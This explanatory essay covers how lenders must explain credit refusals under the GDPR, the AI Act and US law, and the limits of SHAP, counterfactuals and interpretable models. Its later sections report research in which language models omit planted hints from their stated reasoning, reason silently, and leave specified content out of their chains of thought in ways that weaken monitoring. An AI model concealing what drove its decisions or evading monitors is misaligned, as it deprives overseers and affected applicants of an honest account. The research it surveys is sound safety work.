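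The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. In an invented example, the agency might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed explanations of this type soon after the 2017 dispute. Such explanations are short, and a person can act on them, but they do not include the company's reasons for adopting the rule. CK would need to know those reasons to argue that her time at an address is a poor guide to whether she pays her bills.

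The judgment also limits how far companies can rely on secrecy. A company that believes the information would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state cannot decide in advance what EU law requires the authority or court to weigh case by case.

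This procedure lets a judge or regulator check the company's claims, but CK may still have to rely on their assessment. If a company sends an explanation without claiming secrecy, nobody automatically compares the explanation with the model. Data protection authorities can demand the information they need for that comparison, but someone has to prompt them. CK's dispute went back to Vienna more than five years after she won her first ruling.

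### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to automated decisions, but in many banks an officer considers the model's output before deciding. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers these cases. It gives affected people a right to an explanation when a deployer (an organisation using an AI system) bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. These are the systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit scoring, except those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

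The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Alice could therefore ask her bank whether the officer merely confirmed the model's recommendation. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so for a fully automated refusal she would rely on the GDPR.

On paper, the Article 86 right to an explanation already applies, because it keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the amendment leaves unchanged any date it does not specifically address.

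Alice probably cannot use Article 86 yet. The postponed sections include Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system. A lawyer for Alice could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and so does not depend on Article 6. The amended Article 111 is a more serious obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the duties in Chapter III start to apply, the Act covers the companies that supply and use it only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. This limit applies to every credit model that banks use today.

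On the most natural reading, therefore, applicants cannot enforce Article 86 against a bank before 2 December 2027. They may not be able to afterwards either, if the bank keeps an older model without significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

### The American notice

US credit law requires less detail but covers more refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This duty applies whether or not the decision was solely automated.

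Alice's notice might list "debts too high in relation to income" and "insufficient length of credit history". This would be easy to read but would probably fall short of the European standard, because she would not learn how the bank had used these facts.

The duty to explain every credit refusal is unusual even within US law. Vredenburgh contrasts it with employment discrimination law, which requires employers to justify a hiring practice once there is evidence of unfairness, such as a protected group's hiring rate falling below 80% of the most successful group's rate. She suggests the difference makes sense because a single credit refusal usually matters more than one employer's rejection.

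### What Alice's bank would have to write

The standards set different requirements for the bank that uses a model trained on past loans and the bank that gives Alice's whole file to a language model.

| Standard | Model trained on past loans | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for an automated refusal | The data used, how they affected the result, and examples of changes that would have led to approval | The same, based on tests of the model and not on its own account of its reasons |
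| AI Act, Article 86, once it applies | What the score contributed, what the officer contributed, and the main elements of the decision | The same, including whether the officer read the file or only the model's summary |
| US credit law | The principal reasons, usually four at most | The same, with evidence that these reasons really drove the output |
| Vredenburgh's proposal | The general rule, the reasons for it, what helps people to repay, and a free adviser | The same if the bank can find a general rule, and otherwise perhaps a different procedure |

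Suppose, with invented figures, that the model trained on past loans puts Alice's chance of default at 9%, and the bank automatically refuses anyone above 6%. An answer that meets the GDPR standard could fit on one page. The bank would give her both figures and list the main groups of data it used, such as her income, debts and payment record. It would explain that the model treats high debt as a serious risk mainly when the borrower has a short credit history. It would add that she would have passed with debts at 25% of her income instead of 40%, or with eight years of credit history instead of two.

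The bank should also tell Alice how to get a copy of her data, ask for a human review and contest the refusal. The letter need not be longer if the model has hundreds of inputs, because she can check the individual entries in her copy. The bank must test the letter's statements on the version of the model it used for her application, since a plausible general account of lending would not describe the principles "actually applied".

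The bank with the language model cannot just forward the model's paragraph to Alice, since the experiment with paired loan files showed that such a paragraph can leave out what changed the decision. To find out what mattered in her case, the bank would need to run her file again with one detail changed at a time. It should repeat each test, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. It might then be able to tell her that the model refused her original application in 19 runs out of 20, but refused a version with lower debts in only 2. These results would cover only the changes that the bank tried.

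One of those changes should remove any mention of religion. If that turned refusals into approvals, Alice would have strong grounds to contest the decision, because Article 22(4) of the GDPR prohibits automated decisions based on religion and other sensitive data. The exceptions are for explicit consent and for laws that serve a substantial public interest, and both require safeguards for the person affected.

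## Feature scores and counterfactuals as explanations of a decision

When a bank reruns Alice's file through its model, changing one detail at a time, it is making a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. Software can do this for almost any model by submitting altered files and recording the outputs, so the bank does not have to simplify or publish the model. Most post-hoc methods are of two kinds. Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output, and a counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output.

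### Dividing a refusal among the inputs

SHAP, one of the most common attribution methods, uses the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. In a credit model, the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for Alice and its output for a comparison borrower, known as the baseline. The calculation has four steps:

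1. Give every input its baseline value.
2. Switch the inputs to Alice's values one at a time, recording how far the output moves at each switch.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of switching.
4. Score each input by the average movement at its own switch.

As a formula, the score of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have Alice's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

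Suppose a lender uses the model f = x₁ · x₂, where x₁ = 1 means high debt, x₂ = 1 means a short credit history, and f = 1 means refusal. The lender refuses only people who have both problems, and the applicant, at (1, 1), has both.

| Baseline | Order of switching | Movement from x₁ (debt) | Movement from x₂ (history) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
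| | Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | x₂, then x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| | Average | 0 | 1 |

If the baseline is a borrower with neither problem, the applicant's debt and history each get half the responsibility for the decision. If the baseline is a borrower who also has high debt but has a long history, her history gets all of it. Both sets of scores are correct. SHAP normally averages over a group of baseline borrowers, such as a sample of the training data. If half the group had neither problem and half had only high debt, her scores would be 0.25 for debt and 0.75 for history.

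A refused applicant therefore cannot interpret a score without knowing whom the bank compared her with. If the bank used the baseline (1, 0), it could truthfully tell her that debt scored zero. She might conclude that paying off her debts would not help, even though it would get her the loan.

American credit rules let the lender choose the comparison group. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the official guidance allows a comparison with all applicants as well as with those who barely passed. On Alice's scorecard, the comparison with people who barely passed picked out her debt and her credit history. Suppose that applicants as a whole average 17 points for debt, 17 for credit history and 24 for years in their present job. Alice has 8, 7 and 12, so her shortfalls are 9, 10 and 12. These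 are also her Shapley values, because the card only adds up points. If the bank gives two reasons, its letter will name her years in her present job and her credit history, but not her debt.

Other attribution methods can give different scores. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input, measured at the applicant's values. LIME makes many altered copies of the file and fits a linear formula to the model's outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. In the two-input example, Integrated Gradients matches the Shapley values, but the gradient gives both inputs a score of 1, whatever the baseline.

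### The smallest change that would have been enough

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such a change, a computer searches for an altered file x′ that gives the desired output y′ and stays as close as possible to the real file x. It minimises

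λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the computer raises λ until the miss is small enough. The second term is the distance between the two files. Since years and percentages have no common unit, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median. This formula tends to favour changing only a few inputs, which makes the letter shorter.

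Suppose the bank's model predicts an applicant's chance of default, in per cent, as 1 + D × (18 − H) / 80, where D is debt as a percentage of income and H is years of credit history. Alice has D = 40 and H = 2, so her predicted chance of default is 9%. The bank refuses anyone above 6%, so to pass she needs D × (18 − H) to be at most 400. The table gives three ways to meet this condition, with distances for two lenders that use this model but have different customers. The MAD for history is three years at both lenders. The MAD for debt is 10 percentage points at lender A and 5 at lender B.

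| Altered file | Predicted default | Distance, lender A | Distance, lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts 25%, history 2 years | 6% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Debts 40%, history 8 years | 6% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Debts 32%, history 5.5 years | 6% | 1.97 | 2.77 |

Lender A would tell Alice to reduce her debts, and lender B would tell her that she needed a longer credit history. Both would be describing the model correctly, and so would a lender that chose the third row or any of the many other combinations that just pass. Wachter and colleagues accept this and recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

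In tests by Wachter and colleagues, the counterfactuals depended heavily on the distance formula. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, a distance that ignored the different scales of the inputs produced a counterfactual with an impossible average of 5.3. The MAD formula left the average unchanged and raised the exam score to 33.5. Both counterfactuals also changed the student's race to white, which exposed the model's bias. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that mentions only debt, for example, does not show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

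### From the letter to the applicant's life

Alice could cut her debts within months, but adding six years to her credit history would take six years. The distance formula does not reflect this difference. Barocas and colleagues list this among several assumptions hidden in such explanations, the first being that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do.

In their main example, an applicant could get credit by earning $5,000 more a year or by staying in his job for another six months. If a raise would take six months of hard work, he might as well wait. If he finds a better-paid job instead, his time with his employer goes back to zero, and the bank may refuse him again even though he did what it advised in its letter. The bank may never have told him that time in a job counted.

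Advice can also go out of date, since lenders regularly retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the suggested change gets the loan even if the model has changed since. That promise would not help someone who overshoots the target, though, if, for example, the model favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. Most explanations also treat the outcome as yes or no, while a real loan comes with an interest rate. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose the counterfactual that leads to the most profitable loan.

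A lender could give an applicant better advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but collecting this information would intrude on her privacy. It could also let her test how changes to her application would affect the decision. With enough tests, however, applicants could work out the model, and Barocas and colleagues expect firms to resist any tool that reveals their intellectual property.

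### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Few minded if the scores differed, since the methods use different scales. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One recalled an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing.

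The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They used data on criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. The defendants' records had only seven inputs, yet for a neural network trained on them, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse for the loan data, which had 20 inputs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when they scored whole regions instead of single pixels.

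In a further study, the researchers showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, notes that measures of explanation quality do not show which explanation to rely on, because they are based on different ideas of a good explanation and give conflicting results.

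One response is to train the model so that explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of disagreement a setting that developers can adjust during training. A bank using such a model would be less likely to give conflicting explanations of a decision, but two methods that agree can still both be misleading.

Correlated inputs cause a further problem. Income and credit limit, for example, tend to rise together, so one model may rely mainly on income and an equally accurate one mainly on credit limit. If the bank retrains and gets the other model, a faithful ranking of the features has to change, even if applicants see no difference in the decisions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in these circumstances.

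### Scores that do no better than guessing

People often read a positive score as a sign that more of the input would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for many models this reading has no sound basis. Their result covers methods that satisfy two conditions, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output for the applicant and the average output for the baseline.
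- **Linearity:** if the model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would get on its own.

A feature can have a positive score even when increasing it would lower the prediction. Suppose a model predicts repayment from a single input, years in the present job, and gives 60% for a newcomer, 90% at four years, 80% at five and 70% at six. With a newcomer as the baseline, completeness requires the feature's score for an applicant with five years to be 80 − 60, or +20 points. But a sixth year in the job would lower her prediction to 70%.

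The general theorem concerns someone who sees only the score and has to decide whether raising the input would help or hurt. However they use the score, their worst-case rate of correct answers for models where raising the input helps, plus their worst-case rate for models where it hurts, is at most 1. Tossing a coin achieves the same total. The limit arises because the score depends partly on how the model treats baseline borrowers who are nothing like the applicant. If a class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, it contains a model for every combination of score and behaviour near the applicant.

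This result concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on a bank's actual model. For a model that just adds up its inputs, the common methods give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals. They tested whether the scores showed which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

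An alternative is to test the model directly by changing the input and running it again. Suppose the output of a bank's credit model can never change faster than the input, and the bank wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. After *n* random trials, the chance of detecting such an effect is 1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ, or 92% after five trials. For ten inputs that vary together, the bank would need about 20,000 trials. That still takes little compute for a credit model, but the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

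### Explanations from an opponent

A lender might also want to mislead. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, 2019) built models that based decisions only on race or gender, then disguised them from explanation software. One model assessed German loan applicants by gender alone. After the disguise, LIME ranked an innocuous factor, loan payments relative to income, as the most important in 91% of test cases, and SHAP no longer ranked gender first in 85%. For a model that assessed criminal defendants by race alone, the corresponding figures were 100% for LIME and up to 84% for SHAP.

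The models built to hide their bias in SHAP explanations made the same decision as the openly biased models in only 75% to 91% of cases, while those built to hide it in LIME explanations always did. But anyone who compared the decisions for actual men and women would have seen the bias quickly, because hiding it changed the explanations much more than the decisions.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a lender does not even need to cheat. They contrast two situations. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want it to work, so the company has every reason to choose the most helpful explanation. A bank and an applicant who wants to challenge its refusal have opposed interests. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

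1. An explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is correct.
2. For a complicated model, no unique correct account exists of how much each input contributed.
3. The bank can therefore choose among many defensible explanations.
4. It has an incentive to choose one that gives the applicant nothing to contest.
5. So explanations of this kind cannot be relied on to protect her.

Researchers used four methods to explain the same prediction about one person, made by a model with 12 inputs. SHAP gave a large score to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals put the most weight on the ninth. A bank can also change an explanation by adjusting a method's settings, choosing a different comparison group, or training a slightly different model.

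The European Court of Justice requires companies to explain the principles they "actually applied". This rules out invented explanations, but several true ones may remain. A regulator could narrow the choice by prescribing the method, the baseline and the distance formula. That would prevent a bank from picking the explanation it prefers, although the bank would still control the model. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that checking explanations is worthwhile, because an examiner with enough access to test them could usually test the decisions directly. They advise a society unwilling to give lenders any discretion to forbid black boxes and require models that people can interpret.

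### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019. She argued that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it doesn't know which. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants developers to build a readable model from the start. She says this doesn't usually reduce accuracy much when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of previous arrests. One of her example models predicts rearrest with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences, and is about as accurate as a secret commercial score that American courts use.

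Lending looks like a good place for this approach. The data are mostly facts of this kind, and Alice could check a short scorecard line by line. O'Shaughnessy reports that the legal duty to give specific and accurate reasons has made American lenders cautious about complex models and created a market for more readable ones. In 2022, the CFPB warned that lenders could not escape this duty by saying their technology was too complicated to understand. It added that explanations from a simplified copy of the model might not be accurate enough.

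Krishna and colleagues say that complex models often predict better, but a particular bank has to build both kinds of model to find out how much accuracy it would lose with a readable one. If the readable model does as well on past loans, the bank has little reason to use the complex one. If it does worse, some applicants who would have repaid will be refused, and the bank has to weigh the harm to them against the harm to applicants who can't contest an opaque model's refusal.

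Rudin's approach is less useful for text, sound or pictures, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Mittelstadt notes that when a model is too complicated to understand as a whole, people may still understand a single part, such as one branch of a decision tree. As a compromise, the bank that gives Alice's letters and statements to a language model could use the model to extract her income, debts and missed payments, and use a scorecard to make the decision. Alice could then correct any figure that the language model got wrong.

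A readable model can still be unfair. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which models that relied mainly on inputs people considered fair were less accurate and slightly more racist. Krishna and colleagues mention another in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing the models' mistakes.

### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

If a bank officer has the final say, an explanation might help the officer notice that the model is wrong. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles that tested whether explanations improve people's decisions. Participants chose between fixed options, with or without help from an AI system. People given a prediction with an explanation did better than people given no help (4,589 participants), but explanations added little to the prediction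 alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits, so even the small gain may be an overestimate. Whether people saw feature scores, counterfactuals or similar examples made no significant difference.

Explanations seem more clearly connected with trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and its users' trust in it. Higher trust is useful only if the system is trustworthy. An officer who finds the model more convincing, but is no better at spotting its errors, will approve more of its wrong refusals.

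The averages may hide differences between tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment that showed people the prediction and the explanation at separate stages to distinguish their effects. It concludes that the value of AI support depends on the task, and that researchers should measure both how confident people feel and whether they recover from the system's errors. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, also looked at differences between users. According to a summary from their laboratory, CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), combining several styles of explanation may work better than using one, showing the system's confidence could guide people's reliance on it, and personality may matter less than expected.

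These experiments are mostly about people who use a system to make decisions, whereas Alice has already received a decision and wants to know whether to challenge it.

### Grounds for overturning a refusal

An explanation that clashes with common sense does not necessarily give an applicant a reason to complain, although scholars have often assumed that it does. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, agree that this suggests a mistake in the model. But it shows only that the model is wrong about someone with a file like hers, and her own refusal could still be correct.

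A counterfactual about debt takes the refusal as valid and tells Alice what to change, which researchers call recourse. To contest the refusal, she needs evidence that she would have repaid the loan, or that a sound estimate from her true data would have put her below the bank's limit. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards:

- Other models, with equally good support from data and theory, would have approved her.
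- Some of the data about her was wrong, and correcting it would change the decision.
- The model ignored a fact about her that would overturn the decision, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

Alice can look for wrong data herself once she has a copy of her file, and she may know about facts the model didn't take into account. She can't find out what other models would have predicted unless the bank or an expert runs them. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence.

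*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes an explanation as only a basis for contesting a decision, because a person with good evidence also needs somewhere to present it.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a right for affected people to test a decision themselves. Alice could submit altered versions of her file, see whether the decision changes, and use the results in an appeal, without seeing inside the model. She would not depend on the bank's choice of baseline or distance formula, and she could test for the effect of religion even if the bank had mentioned only debt in its letter. Banks would probably object that applicants could use the tests to copy or game the model. Limiting the number of tests would reduce that risk, and an applicant with one suspicion may need only a few.

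## Explaining a language model by its stated reasoning or its internal workings

If the bank gives Alice's whole file to a language model and the model refuses her, the bank can ask it why. Developers now train many models to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer, so the bank may have two accounts of the refusal, one written before the decision and one written for Alice afterwards.

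While the model reads the file, it also computes millions of intermediate numbers that do not appear in the text it writes. Researchers can translate some of these numbers into concepts that people recognise.

### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces the reader. A paragraph about Alice's debt is plausible because sensible lenders worry about debt. A language model can write such a paragraph whether or not debt affected its decision, because it has learned from a great deal of text in which people give sensible reasons. A faithful explanation can also be implausible, as it would be if the model refused Alice because her covering letter contained the word "urgently".

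A reader can judge whether a model's stated reasoning is plausible by reading it, but judging whether it is faithful requires an experiment. In one kind of experiment, researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it, and see whether the final answer changes. If the model gives the same answer despite corrupted reasoning, the text probably contributed little. Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of such changes on Claude models' answers varied greatly from task to task.

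### Planting a hint

The more common experiment plants a cause and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 models with publicly available weights, in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
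3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

A bank could run the same test. Suppose it takes 100 files that its model approves and adds a line to each saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the model now refuses 30 of them, and its stated reasoning acknowledges the manager's opinion in 12 of those, the rate is 40%. The other 70 files don't count, because the line didn't change the decision.

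Chen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published the best-known results in 2025. According to Young, when a hint had changed a model's answer, the stated reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is no sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models during training for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

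Young's own rates are higher. The models he tested switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The table gives the results for six of these models. In the strict count, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The loose count accepted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The last column comes from a rougher keyword search of the final answer.

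| Model | Reasoning acknowledges hint (strict) | Reasoning acknowledges hint (loose) | Final answer mentions hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgment, and that the model itself may have changed. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models under the strict count and first under the loose one. A supplier that advertises a faithfulness rate therefore tells the bank little unless it also describes the hints and the judge. Young also found no strong relationship between a model's number of weights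 and its faithfulness rate.

The strict count varied widely with the type of hint. It was 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for the professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a statement that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. A loan file might contain information similar to the last two, such as an officer's opinion or a record of an earlier refusal.

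For the professor's opinion, the loose count was 97.3%, so the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor. But in many cases the judge did not think the answer rested on the professor's view. A bank's model could likewise mention Alice's religion, call it irrelevant, and still be influenced by it.

Alice would normally see only the final answer. Across the 12 models, keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress what their reasoning acknowledged. But the final answers may omit the hint simply because they are short, since the prompt asked the model to select exactly one option. Either way, the paragraph that a bank would forward to an applicant is a poorer record than the reasoning behind it.

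*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to how these tests define faithfulness, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. This might be true of the earlier pair of loan files that differed only in a mention of religion. The model called the debt an "insurmountable concern" in only one of them. Perhaps the mention of religion led the model to describe the debt this way, and that description led to the refusal. The stated reasoning would then be accurate about the last step but leave out the first. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as a record of computation, but it doesn't help an applicant who objects to the influence of religion on the decision.

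### Reasoning that the model does not write down

A model's written reasoning leaves out any step the model doesn't write down. On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

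AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier had managed problems of about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and don't translate directly into credit decisions. But assessing a personal loan file probably takes less reasoning than a 40-minute competition problem, so a model of this kind may be able to decide the application before writing anything.

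The trend seems to follow from making models better. Wang and colleagues, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models reason better without writing when their perplexity after the first stage of training is lower. Perplexity comes from the loss, the measure of error in predicting the next token:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.1 every time has a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. At a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5. Developers work to lower perplexity because this makes a model more capable in general, and its ability to reason silently also improves. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies, but expect written reasoning to become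 less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

Researchers have also studied whether a model can control what appears in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models were bad at this, which the company considered reassuring. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网科技, the finding applies to models given explicit instructions, and AISI has no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

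Explicit instructions are a realistic worry for a credit applicant. The bank writes the model's instructions and benefits if the reasoning contains nothing to contest. The reasoning about one loan is also far shorter than tens of thousands of words. The bank could tell the model never to discuss nationality or religion, perhaps in an honest attempt to prevent discrimination. An applicant who later obtained the reasoning would find no mention of either and could not tell whether the instruction had changed the decisions or only the text.

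### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Many researchers still regard written reasoning as one of the best sources of information about a model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described it as a new opportunity for safety because people can read it and look for an intention to misbehave. They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity might be fragile.

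Experiments support the claim that a model's stated reasoning is informative. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning catches more than one that sees only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. Incomplete reasoning is still useful because it can reveal some causes of the model's behavior even when it leaves out others.

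Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

Here H is uncertainty, in bits. If a model approves half of all applicants, someone who knows nothing else has 1 bit of uncertainty about each decision. If the reasoning always reveals the decision, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways, for instance because training had compressed it. The method improved all three without a monitor during training, which avoids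 the risk of teaching a model to write whatever satisfies the monitor.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict what a model will do, but less so for Alice, because a text can predict an output perfectly and leave out its cause. Reasoning that always calls the debt "insurmountable" before a refusal carries the full 1 bit, even if religion determined when the model used the word. The result on longer reasoning also has limited relevance to her, because it suggests that written reasoning works best as a safeguard on long and difficult tasks, and a decision about one small loan is short and simple.

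### Turning activity into concepts

If the model's text leaves out a cause, researchers can look for it in the model's activations, the numbers that its units, or neurons, produce as it processes an input. A single neuron is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons.

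A toy network with two neurons can hold three concepts in this way. The first concept is the pattern (1, 0), the second is (−0.5, 0.87) and the third is (−0.5, −0.87). To score a concept, we multiply the network's activity by the concept's pattern, number by number, and add the products. If the activity is (1, 0), the first concept scores 1 and the other two each score −0.5. The scores make it clear which concept is active as long as only one is active at a time, although neither neuron stands for a concept by itself.

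Researchers recover such patterns by training a second network to imitate parts of the first while using only a few components at once. These components are called features. In simplified form, the second network rebuilds a layer's output as

output ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where dᵢ is the fixed pattern that belongs to feature i, and fᵢ is how active the feature is, which is zero for nearly all features on any given text. Researchers then collect passages in which a feature is active and give it a label. A feature that is active wherever a text mentions Texas gets the label "Texas".

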